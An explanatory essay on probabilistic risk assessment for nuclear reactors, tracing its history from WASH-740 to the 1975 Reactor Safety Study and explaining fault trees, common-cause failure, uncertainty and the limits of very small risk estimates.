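# Probabilistic risk assessment of catastrophic hazards and its credibility with regulators and the public

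## What the method estimates and why governments wanted a number

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates what can go wrong in a system, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, traces this standard three-part definition to John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan in 1981. The best-known use of PRA is in nuclear power, where a severe accident could hurt a great many people but almost never happens. An analyst works through the three parts for each accident sequence (for example, a pipe breaks, a pump then fails to start and the fuel overheats) and adds up the results. For a reactor, the main result is usually the core damage frequency, which is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) in which the fuel overheats and is seriously damaged. At a core damage frequency of one in 10,000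 per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have about one such accident a century.

Regulators worked without such numbers for decades, and in part they still do. A deterministic rule requires a plant to withstand specified accidents, whatever their probability. Designers listed the "design-basis" accidents they judged credible and built the plant to survive them. In Bartel's example, the list included loss of electricity from the grid but not a meteor strike. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have used a burst coolant pipe as an example. The plant must cope with breaks of various sizes after losing either its own power supply or the grid's, and with one further active component, such as a pump, out of order. An inspector can check a plant against such a rule, but *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, an explainer for general readers by What is Nuclear, complains that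 the rule doesn't show how much risk remains.

Both approaches rest on a few ideas about backup. Redundancy means having more components than the job needs, so that one can fail without loss of the function. An example is a household that keeps two identical torches for power cuts. Diversity means using different kinds of component for the same function, so that one defect is less likely to disable them all. A household with a torch and some candles still has light if it buys a bad batch of batteries. Defence in depth means having several successive barriers, each meant to work if the one before it fails. The barriers against a kitchen fire might be a stove with an automatic cut-off, then a smoke alarm, then an extinguisher by the door.

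Failures are independent when one occurring does not change the probability of the other. Suppose a mains-powered alarm clock fails to ring on one morning in 100, and a wind-up clock does the same. If the failures are independent, the probability that both clocks fail on the same morning is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. Analysts arrive at very small accident probabilities by multiplying in this way. The result is too low when a single cause can disable both parts, as when a power cut stops two mains-powered clocks. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail together because someone maintained both incorrectly.

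### A number for something that has not happened

Analysts can estimate the rate of car crashes by counting them, but in the 1960s there were no reactor catastrophes to count. If a fleet has run for N reactor-years without a catastrophe, a statistician can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/N per reactor-year. (At a rate of exactly 3/N, a fleet would still have about a one in 20 chance of running that long without a catastrophe.) Supporting a claim of one in a million per reactor-year from experience alone would take three million reactor-years with no catastrophe, or 3,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 reactors. PRA instead starts with the failure rates of pumps, valves and relays, which fail often enough to count. The analyst uses diagrams such as event trees and fault trees to combine those rates into a rate for the catastrophe.

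Nobody can check the estimate directly, so people who call it "credible" may mean different things: that accidents would occur at about the stated rate, that the estimate is good enough for a regulator to act on, or that the public believes it. Even a badly inaccurate number can be good enough to act on if the analysis correctly identifies the plant's weak points, while an accurate one may not be if nobody can show why it deserves trust. Early in the history of reactor safety, officials wanted a number to act on, and then a number to reassure people with, well before anyone could calculate an accurate one.

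### WASH-740

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the NRC's historian, starts at Hanford, the site in Washington state where reactors made plutonium for American bombs. Hanford alarmed a committee of outside experts on reactor hazards at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear energy. The committee first proposed keeping reactors far from people. According to Bartel, it wanted an empty zone around each reactor with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts, or five miles for a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts. Even Hanford was too small for that. In 1950 the committee remarked that other industries assessed risk by probability, and that its worries would be settled if someone could show that disaster was a one-in-a-million event.

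General Electric, the contractor at Hanford, tried to supply such a number. In 1953 its statistics director proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, examining each link separately and then combining the results, an approach recognisable as PRA. Eight months later the company conceded that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff struggled to imagine all the paths to failure, and the failure records did not suit the calculation. It was also a problem that neither the statisticians nor the engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics.

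Congress then needed an estimate because it was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, a law to indemnify the nuclear industry against the costs of an accident. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how bad an accident could be, and Brookhaven National Laboratory did the analysis. The AEC published the results in 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, known as WASH-740. For a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, WASH-740 estimated that an accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage if the reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed.

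The AEC had no calculated probability to set beside those figures, so it polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that no one would ever know the exact value. Bartel reports that some of the experts refused to give a number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that one could be determined. The reassuring probability, unlike the frightening death figures, therefore rested on opinion rather than calculation. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the deaths, and a later AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, called the report an albatross.

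### The update that the AEC withheld

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for a new edition, and one member expected modern containment buildings and safety systems to improve the results. They could not, because the study again assumed that the safety systems failed, and reactors had grown. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), which draws on the AEC's files, reports that Brookhaven now modelled a 1,000-megawatt electric reactor and found that an accident could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause $17 billion of damage. Wellock mentions a worst case of perhaps 45,000 deaths, while Walker writes that Brookhaven decided not to estimate casualties.

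Clifford Beck, who led the work for the AEC, hoped that low probabilities would put these consequences in proportion, and he commissioned estimates from a contractor, the Planning Research Corporation. From 1,500 reactor-years of operating data, its analysts were 95 per cent certain that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. When a record contains no catastrophes, the 95 per cent upper limit is about three divided by the number of reactor-years, which here gives one in 500. The analysts believed the true chance was smaller but had no data to show it. Wellock points out that at one in 500 a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year, but the figure is an upper limit and should not be read as a forecast.

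A second estimate, which its makers called "quasi-quantitative", combined judgement, failure data and block diagrams of the plant's systems. The result was between 10^-8 and 10^-16 per year. That range runs from one accident in 100 million years to one in ten million billion years, which is some 700,000 times the age of the universe. AEC regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

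The two results are technically compatible, since 10^-16 is also less than one in 500, but the limit supported by the operating record was about thirteen powers of ten higher than the more optimistic estimates. A number that depends so heavily on the method is no basis for a licence. It was not much use for reassurance either, because the only figure backed by real data was the one that would have alarmed the public most.

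Price-Anderson was also up for renewal, which gave the AEC a further problem. An estimate of mild consequences would weaken the case for the indemnity, while an estimate of severe ones would help the coal lobby and people fighting reactors near their homes. Industry reviewers urged the agency to keep the results to itself. One commissioner, John Palfrey, saw how this would look. He told his colleagues that the AEC was treating the risk as "small enough to impose on large populations, but not small enough" for the reactor manufacturers to carry, though he eventually went along with the decision. In June 1965 the AEC's chairman sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter with no estimate of damages, only an acknowledgment that they could be "substantially more" than in 1957. Walker thinks the secrecy did little harm to science because the drafts contained no great advance in method. The secrecy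 failed to protect public confidence, because word of the update got out, and by 1973, with a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatening to sue for it, the AEC decided it had to release it.

### How safe is safe enough?

Until 1966 the AEC could argue that a containment building would hold whatever a wrecked reactor released. That year, experts reviewing two large new reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, realised that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the building too. General Electric proposed using redundancy to make the emergency cooling so dependable that no core would ever melt. Beck replied that the company undervalued "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective", an argument for diversity and defence in depth. The AEC refused to accept reliable cooling as a substitute for containment, though its draft design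 criteria of 1967 put more weight on the reliability of cooling and power systems. As Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, put it, "reactor safety became 'probabilistic,' not 'deterministic.'" He and his colleagues now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but so improbable that reactors were still safe.

That argument requires a probability and a standard for how low it must be. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed such a standard in 1967. He thought it arbitrary to regulate by a short list of chosen accidents and wanted to consider the whole range, each with its likelihood and consequences. He drew a limit line on a graph of accident probability against the size of the release of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope that escapes in reactor accidents. Accidents below the line were tolerable. If the line had kept probability times release constant,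 a release ten times as large would have had to be ten times rarer. Farmer required large releases to be rarer still because he believed that people mind one big accident more than many small ones, so his engineering standard included a judgement about public feeling.

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, extended the idea in 1969 to technology in general. He used accident and disease records, along with insurance tables on the value of a life, to draw curves of the risk that people accept for a given benefit, and he found nuclear power safer than almost anything else. He wrote that this approach could give a rough answer to the question "How safe is safe enough?", and he wanted regulators to adopt it. He and Weinberg also took the case to the public, saying that the chance of a serious reactor accident was like that of an airliner plunging into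 Yankee Stadium during a World Series game, a comparison described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*.

Starr's proposal helped to found risk analysis as a field. Its weakness was that it compared the risks of driving and disease, which were measured by counting deaths, with the risk of a reactor catastrophe, which was estimated by calculation and judgement. Starr also assumed that people who saw the numbers would be persuaded.

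### One in 400 trillion

A dispute that began in 1969 indicated how far the calculations could be trusted. When something upsets a running reactor, such as a loss of feedwater, control rods must enter the core to stop the chain reaction, which engineers call a scram. NRC staff later expected five to eight upsets per reactor-year that would have serious consequences if the scram failed, so the reliability of the shutdown system matters a great deal.

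E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisory committee, warned that a common cause could disable the whole shutdown system however many duplicate parts it had. Giachetti's *Contribution of Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS) to Core Melt* describes a precedent at the Kahl reactor in Germany in 1963, where a manufacturing change had left the coating on the shutdown relays sticky, and they stayed closed when they should have opened. Routine testing caught the fault. Epler estimated that a scram would fail about once in 1,000 demands. At that rate, 1,000 reactors with one upset a year each would have about one failed shutdown a year.

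The AEC's staff also estimated about one in 1,000. The reactor vendors claimed one in a million to one in ten million, or lower, and General Electric claimed 2.4 × 10^-15, about one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called this "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

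Five components that each fail once in 1,000 demands will all fail together once in 10^15 demands if their failures are independent. General Electric's analysis may have been more elaborate, but a figure as small as the company's has to come from multiplication, since nobody can test a shutdown system 400 trillion times. But if one demand in 10,000 meets a defect that all five components share, such as a sticky coating, the system fails about once in 10,000 demands, and a sixth component of the same kind would not help. The failure rate therefore depends almost entirely on the probability of the shared defect, and Giachetti says the dispute took so long to settle because that probability was uncertain. In June 1980, with the dispute still going on, 76 of the 185 control rods at a reactor at Browns Ferry failed to insert fully. This was a partial failure, and one event is not enough to establish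 a rate, but dozens of rods would be very unlikely to stick at once if they failed independently.

The quarrel also led the AEC's staff to set an informal numerical safety goal, their first. The probability of a major accident should be no more than one in a million, and that of any single scenario, such as a failed scram, no more than one in ten million. Wellock notes that it would take generations of operating experience to establish whether a plant met the goal.

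By then others were also asking for the AEC's numbers. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required the agency to write environmental impact statements for new plants. It left out the worst accidents on the ground that their probability, which it judged to be 10^-8, was not credible. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted more than judgement to support that claim. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update of WASH-740; the AEC refused but promised him a new study that would include probabilities. This became the Reactor Safety Study, the first full PRA of nuclear power plants. Congress had abolished the AEC by the time the final version appeared in October 1975, so the NRC, its successor as regulator, published it.

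## How a risk number is calculated and where it can go wrong

The Reactor Safety Study combined event trees with fault trees, and analysts still follow much the same steps. Two engineering societies sponsored a manual of the method, Hickman's *PRA Procedures Guide* (1983). In an invented example, a reactor loses its normal cooling 0.01 times a year, or about once a century. It then depends on two emergency pumps, either of which can keep the core cool alone. Each pump fails one in every 100 times it is needed.

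An NRC study of an unnamed American site with two pressurised-water reactors provides real figures. Hunter, Schroeder and colleagues (2022) describe the core damage model in one volume of *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project*, and Sancaktar, Wood and colleagues (2022) summarise the results for a single reactor in another. The NRC tells readers not to use the figures to judge the actual plant, because its staff altered some of the owner's information and the original model describes the plant as it was in 2012.

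### Drawing the trees

The analyst begins by listing initiating events, the first disturbances in an accident, and gives each a frequency per year. Hunter and colleagues include a turbine trip, a loss of feedwater, coolant leaks of several sizes, a burst steam generator tube and a loss of power from the grid. The invented reactor has only one, loss of cooling, at 0.01 a year.

An event tree maps what can happen after each initiating event. It forks wherever a safety function may work or fail, and each path through the forks is an accident sequence that ends with the core either safe or damaged. After a loss of grid power, the forks cover whether the diesel generators supply electricity, whether a steam-driven pump delivers water, whether the seals on the main coolant pumps hold and whether grid power comes back in time. The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of the initiating event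 multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path. Those probabilities depend on what has already happened, since an electric pump that is normally reliable cannot run in a blackout.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as success, such as how many pumps must work to cool the core. In the invented reactor, either pump is enough, so the core overheats only when both fail, which has a probability of one in 10,000. If the reactor needed both pumps, the core would overheat when either failed. The probability of that is about one in 50, so accidents would be about 200 times as frequent.

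A fault tree supplies the probability at a fork. NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* describes it as a deductive method: the analyst starts with a system failure and works back to the component failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. For two pumps with nothing in common, the tree is one AND gate above "pump A fails" and "pump B fails". If the failures are independent, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-4, and the sequence has a frequency of 0.01 × 10^-4 = 10^-6 a year, or one accident in a million years.

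Now suppose that both pumps draw their water through one valve, which sticks shut on one demand in 10,000. Line A delivers nothing if pump A fails or the valve sticks, and the same goes for line B. An analyst who worked out each line separately would get a failure probability of 0.0101 for each, and the product would be about 1.02 × 10^-4, hardly worse than before. But the same valve is in both lines. Writing A and B for the pump failures and V for the stuck valve, Boolean algebra gives:

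(A or V) and (B or V) = V or (A and B)

The system fails if the valve sticks or if both pumps fail. The correct probability is therefore about 2 × 10^-4, and the sequence frequency doubles to 2 × 10^-6 a year. The stuck valve and the failure of both pumps are the minimal cut sets, which *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* defines as the minimal combinations of component failures that make the system fail. A stuck valve together with a failed pump A would also disable the system, but that combination isn't minimal because the stuck valve is enough alone. A cut set with only one member, such as the stuck valve, is a weak point that extra pumps cannot fix.

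The calculation includes the shared valve because it was drawn in the fault tree, but any shared causes left out of the tree need separate treatment as common-cause failures. A real model is also far larger, and Hunter and colleagues describe more than 40 fault trees for safety functions, plus seven support systems such as instrument air and service water. To keep the calculation manageable, the software drops very rare cut sets, and Sancaktar and colleagues set the cut-off at 10^-12 a year.

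### Failure rates and human errors

Analysts take component failure rates from plant and industry records. They distinguish a machine that fails to start from one that starts and then stops. In the NRC study, the emergency diesel generators have to run for 24 hours.

The calculation also needs probabilities for human error, which can affect the result more than equipment failures do. In the updated version of the NRC model, the most important single failure, apart from the initiating events, is that operators do not restore the plant's systems after power returns from a blackout. Sancaktar and colleagues took its probability, 0.057, from the plant owner's own PRA. It is high mainly because the task has many steps, and the error contributes to over 25 per cent of the core damage frequency. If operators had to start the invented reactor's pumps by hand and failed that often, the accident frequency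 would be about 570 times as high, and better pumps would make almost no difference. One error can also make another more likely, because a crew that has misread the situation may go on misreading it. Hunter and colleagues therefore assess the dependence between human errors as a separate step.

The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage. For the plant as of 2012, Sancaktar and colleagues calculated 6.5 × 10^-5 per year of reactor operation, or about one accident in 15,000 years. Losses of grid power accounted for 61 per cent of this total. It fell to 2.7 × 10^-5 when they updated the model to include better pump seals, the portable emergency equipment that the industry calls FLEX, and the option of running the steam-driven pump without electrical power.

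### From core damage to deaths

NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* divides PRA into three levels, and everything so far belongs to Level 1. A Level 2 PRA estimates whether the containment building holds after core damage and, if it does not, how much radioactive material escapes and when. A Level 3 PRA accounts for the weather, the surrounding population and the evacuation to estimate early deaths, later cancers and economic losses. Each level uses the results of the one before. If the invented reactor's containment fails in one core damage accident in ten, releases occur 10^-7 times a year. If a release gives a particular neighbour a one in 100 chance of a fatal cancer, that neighbour's risk is 10^-9 a year.

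At the plant the NRC studied, as it stood in 2012, about 1 per cent of core damage accidents would lead to a large early release, and in about 64 per cent the containment would fail later. The risk of fatal cancer to an individual within ten miles was 2.6 × 10^-8 a year. Early deaths were much rarer, mainly because people would have time to leave. Sancaktar and colleagues calculate that accidents causing more than one early death within 50 miles would happen less than once in 100 billion years, though they say the uncertainty is large.

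### How uncertainty passes through the calculation

Modern PRAs add a fourth question to Garrick and Kaplan's three, which is how confident the analysts are in their answers. A pump's failure rate of one in 100 demands, for example, is only an estimate. The analyst therefore replaces each input with a probability distribution, draws a random value from each, calculates the core damage frequency and repeats this many times. The NRC mentions Monte Carlo and Latin hypercube sampling as methods for this. The results form a probability distribution for the core damage frequency.

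The draws have to reflect what the analyst does not know. Suppose the two pumps are the same model, and its true failure probability is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.018. The average is still 0.01. But both pumps share the same true value, so the probability that both fail is either 0.000004 or 0.000324, with an average of 0.000164. The mean frequency of the sequence is then 1.64 × 10^-6 a year instead of 10^-6. The pumps still fail independently once the true value is fixed, so the increase comes entirely from uncertainty about the value they share.

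Analysts often describe an uncertain rate by a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the rate follows the familiar bell curve. This suits a quantity that could as easily be ten times higher as ten times lower than the best guess. The median is the value that the true rate is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The mean is larger because the few very high values pull the average up. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then:

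- the 95th percentile divided by the median is e^(1.645σ)
- the mean divided by the median is e^(σ²/2)

When the 95th percentile is ten times the median, σ is 2.303/1.645, or 1.40, and the mean is e^0.98, or about 2.7, times the median. If the two-pump sequence has a median frequency of 10^-6 a year with that spread, its mean frequency is 2.7 × 10^-6 a year. Two analysts who agree on everything can therefore publish figures that differ almost threefold if one reports the median and the other the mean. The expected number of accidents in a fleet depends on the mean.

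In the updated NRC model, the 95th percentile of the core damage frequency was only 8.4 times the 5th. Sancaktar and colleagues call this a tight distribution and suspect that the large number of inputs masks the few very uncertain ones. When they repeated the analysis for weather-related power losses alone, the ratio rose to 16. Both ranges cover only uncertainty about the model's inputs, not omitted accidents or wrong assumptions.

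### Accidents that nobody listed

The core damage frequency is a sum over the accident sequences that analysts have identified. A missing sequence contributes zero to it, whatever its real frequency. If the invented reactor also had an unsuspected accident that happened 10^-5 times a year, its true risk would be eleven times the calculated one, and the calculation would not reveal the difference. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that completeness in the mathematical sense is "conceptually impossible". An analyst can at most argue that the missing sequences would add little to the total.

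Some omissions are deliberate. NRC (2022) excludes sabotage and terrorism. PRAs have traditionally covered one reactor core at a time, although an earthquake can strike every reactor on a site at once. The figure of 6.5 × 10^-5 covers only faults and floods inside the plant while the reactor is running. The NRC covers fires, earthquakes and high winds in other volumes, and it issued its draft overview of accidents at low power and during shutdown, *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 5)*, only in 2025. A Federal Register notice reports that, for all hazards to the running reactor combined, the plant still has a substantial margin to the NRC's health objectives, but noticeably smaller margins for core damage and large early releases.

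Leaving possible accidents out of a risk model makes the total too low, which is the error regulators fear most. A model can also overstate risk by leaving out actions that would limit the harm. Sancaktar and colleagues expect that operators would keep trying after core damage in a blackout, but they gave no credit for those efforts because estimating how reliably operators would carry them out was generally beyond the state of practice.

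### When records run out

Even an ordinary component may have been tested too few times for analysts to estimate its failure probability precisely. Suppose a pump is tested once a month and has passed its last 100 tests, a record of more than eight years. The 95 per cent upper limit on its failure probability is still about 0.03. At that limit, two such pumps would fail together on nine demands in 10,000, and the sequence would occur 9 × 10^-6 times a year, nine times the original estimate. Analysts can narrow the range by using records from similar pumps elsewhere, but they then have to judge how similar the pumps are.

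For new equipment there may be no useful record. Sancaktar and colleagues used expert judgement to estimate a 0.3 probability that FLEX would fail in a long blackout, and used the same figure for the back-up plan of keeping the steam-driven pump running. When they varied these numbers with the new seals in place, the core damage frequency was 5.7 × 10^-5 if both measures always failed and 2.4 × 10^-5 if they always worked. The judgement could change the total by a factor of no more than about 2.4, because many accidents at this plant do not depend on either measure. On the invented reactor, which has only one sequence, an error in a judged probability would change the total by the same factor.

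*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment in public debate, defends the use of such judgements. It argues that risk management cannot avoid imprecise and contested probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a choice, which a decision-maker has to compare with the others on the same rough evidence. This is a good reason to use a judged probability, but it does not make the number more accurate, and the kind of test that Sancaktar and colleagues ran shows how much depends on that number.

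### When the analysis itself is wrong

Even with a complete list and good data, the choice of model can matter more than the data. Sancaktar and colleagues followed each accident for seven days. When they stopped at about two days instead, assuming that help would have ended the release by then, the frequency of large releases fell by around 70 per cent. They also assumed that any dose of radiation, however small, raises cancer risk in proportion to the dose. An alternative model that ignores very small doses cut the estimated cancer risk by a factor of more than 100. Sampling from the pump data would not have revealed either difference.

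Those are doubts that the analysts knew about and could test. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with the flaws that nobody has noticed. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe, they point out, has really calculated its probability on the condition that the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the analysis is sound. Then:

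P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The published figure is only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the analysis is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the analysis has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the analysis is unsound. The possibility of an unsound analysis then contributes 10^-3 × 10^-3, or one in a million. This is almost all of the overall probability, which is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure.

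Ord and colleagues use "sound" to mean adequate for the precision required, and they divide the ways an argument can fall short into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on flawed theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

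They also offer evidence that a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not too pessimistic. One statistical model of the biomedical literature implied that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Neither figure measures the error rate of risk assessments, for which they found no reliable statistics. But the exact rate hardly matters when the published estimate is very small. If the chance of a flaw in the example were one in 10,000, the result would still be about 100 times the published figure.

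Some people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis of the collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from an exotic form of matter below 2 × 10^-9 a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. It did have a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, however high the risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years.

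When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, they got a limit of 10^-12 a year, lower than the original, so the flaw in the analysis did not mean that the collider was more dangerous. Ord and colleagues' correction depends entirely on P(X|not A), the probability of disaster given a flaw, which they admit is the hardest term to estimate. Their formula gives good reason to distrust a figure of one in a billion, but it does not establish that one in a million is right, because the second one in 1,000 in the example is an assumption.

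An unknown flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. A more troubling objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses a similar worry called "Pascal's mugging", in which a big enough claimed disaster outweighs any improbability. Ord and colleagues answer that where no mechanism links the pencil to a catastrophe, *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. They add that analysts can reduce the doubt with independent arguments. Physicists did this for black holes in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. They argued that any black hole would evaporate. If it did not, it would keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made dangerous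 ones. If that was wrong too, black holes would have destroyed very dense stars long ago.

Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote that analysis, has nonetheless spoken of probabilities below 10^-40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes this figure and makes the same argument for courts, that the chance of such a number being wrong is far greater than the chance of disaster it states.

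Estimates of reactor risk vary widely, and the argument affects some much more than others. For each estimate, the table allows for a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw and, if there is one, a one in 1,000 chance of the event each year.

| Estimate | Published, per year | With the allowance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage at the NRC's plant (2012) | 6.5 × 10^-5 | 6.6 × 10^-5 | about 1 per cent more |
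| Two-pump sequence | 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-6 | doubled |
| Example of Ord and colleagues | 10^-9 | 10^-6 | 1,000 times |
| More than one early death within 50 miles of the NRC's plant | 10^-11 | 10^-6 | 100,000 times |

The allowance is arbitrary, but the pattern is not sensitive to it. Under a much more pessimistic assumption, a one in ten chance that the core damage figure is ten times too low, the expected frequency would not quite double, to 1.2 × 10^-4. A core damage frequency near one in 10,000 can therefore remain credible despite considerable doubt about the analysis, but an estimate of less than one accident in 100 billion years would require a calculation more reliable than any human calculation is known to be.

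### Rankings and totals

Defenders of PRA reply that it can show which failures matter most even if its total is far off, so they don't consider the total its main product. In published slides, PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, separates the question of how safe a facility is from that of how best to manage its risk, and notes that a single number gives a decision-maker little information about what to fix. Lewis and colleagues likewise recommended using the trees to map accident sequences where the data were too poor to calculate a total.

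The reply holds if the error multiplies the frequency of every sequence by the same factor, but often it doesn't. Suppose the invented reactor also has a pipe that bursts and damages the core 5 × 10^-7 times a year. The two-pump sequence, at 10^-6, ranks first. Now suppose the pumps fail on one demand in 200, half as often as the analyst thought. The pump's failure probability enters the calculation twice, so the sequence's frequency falls to a quarter, 2.5 × 10^-7. The pipe's frequency does not change, so the pipe now ranks first. The ranking also leaves out any accident the analyst omitted.

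The NRC study allows a rough test, because Sancaktar and colleagues ranked the same plant's accidents before and after adding the new seals, FLEX and the credit for the steam-driven pump. Loss of grid power ranked first both times, though its share of the core damage frequency fell from 61 to 47 per cent. Loss of service water fell from second place, with 13.5 per cent, to below several others, with 5.5 per cent. A medium-sized coolant leak rose to second although its own frequency had not changed. Two failures of electrical equipment, which had together contributed nearly a third of the total, lost most of their importance. Much of this change reflects real improvements to the plant rather than mistakes, but a study that overlooked the same equipment would have got the ranking wrong in the same way.

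Rankings are even less reliable when the contributions are close. In the updated model, the medium-sized leak accounts for 8.7 per cent of the total and the loss of either of two electrical supply lines for 8.4 per cent, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The supply lines also rank too high, because the analysts had not credited FLEX in the leading accident sequences that begin with their loss, all of which it could prevent. An engineer deciding what to improve could rely on the finding, shared by both versions of the model, that loss of grid power ranked first among the accidents they covered, but would have to check the assumptions behind anything lower on the list.

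## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the loss of its endorsement

The study the AEC had promised Senator Gravel began as a job for a few staff members, with a budget of about $200,000. Wellock reports that the AEC's regulators were so busy with licence applications that they made no progress on it. Meanwhile the agency's reputation was worsening. In 1971 a federal court, ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant, ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental impact statements. In January 1972 the agency opened hearings on emergency core cooling, where opponents accused it of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with it. The AEC decided it needed an outsider, and in March Stephen Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan the work. The study eventually involved 60 people, took three years and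 cost about $4 million.

Neither Hanauer nor Rasmussen expected a precise answer. Hanauer wondered whether the AEC dared attempt such a study before it knew how, and Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision. The final report, NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), reprints the instructions of August 1972, in which the AEC acknowledged that the results would "of necessity" be imprecise in some respects. Rasmussen's team also knew that earlier calculations of this kind had tended to produce failure rates too low to match experience.

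### What officials wanted

Tom Murley, an AEC staff member who helped Rasmussen find people for the study, kept a notebook of the agency's internal debate, which Wellock draws on. The general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, thought the study would "bury WASH-740", the 1957 report with the frightening death figures. The chairman, James Schlesinger, hoped for much the same and expected the results to show that existing designs were far more cautious than necessary. Saul Levine, who ran the project day to day, wanted a tool that regulators could use on difficult problems such as the dispute over failed scrams.

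Commissioner James Ramey was the hardest to persuade. He remembered the update of WASH-740 that the AEC had withheld in 1965, and he did not want Rasmussen to study the consequences of accidents before showing convincingly that accidents were unlikely. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," Ramey said at one meeting. But he saw a use for the study in public relations, and he added a section comparing nuclear risks with those of cars, aeroplanes and lifts, which became the Executive Summary.

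Rasmussen won Ramey over in May 1973 with a rough estimate that a core melt with serious health consequences had a probability of one in a million. He estimated that the worst case would cause 1,400 early deaths and occur once in ten billion years. Wellock describes this estimate as more judgement than method, because Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then. Before the team had calculated its results, Rasmussen told Congress's Joint Committee in September that he expected his report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power, and the AEC began telling the public in its environmental impact statements that the study would deal with the probability of the worst accidents.

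### From two reactors to a hundred

The team drew event trees and fault trees for Surry 1, a pressurised-water reactor, and Peach Bottom 2, a boiling-water reactor. It used a computer to estimate the harm from 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population, drawing on census data and weather records from reactor sites. It then extended the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be operating in the United States by about 1980.

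The draft that the AEC published in August 1974 put the probability of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, nearly 60 times the one in a million that people at the agency had come to expect. The final report of October 1975 put it at about one in 20,000, or a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year across 100 reactors.

The causes were also unexpected. The AEC's design rules and the 1972 hearings had concentrated on a sudden break in a large coolant pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, human error and transients (upsets that require the reactor to shut down, such as a loss of grid power) contributed more. The largest contributor to core melt at the pressurised-water reactor was a problem with check valves, which are meant to let water flow in only one direction. According to Lewis and colleagues, this problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978.

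The study found core melts fairly likely but concluded that the public risk was very low because it estimated that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant. The table uses the final report's figures. Its last column divides the frequency of core melts by that of each more serious accident.

| Accident | Chance per reactor-year | Chance per year, 100 reactors | Share of core melts |
|---|---|---|---|
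| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 | all |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 150 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5,000 |

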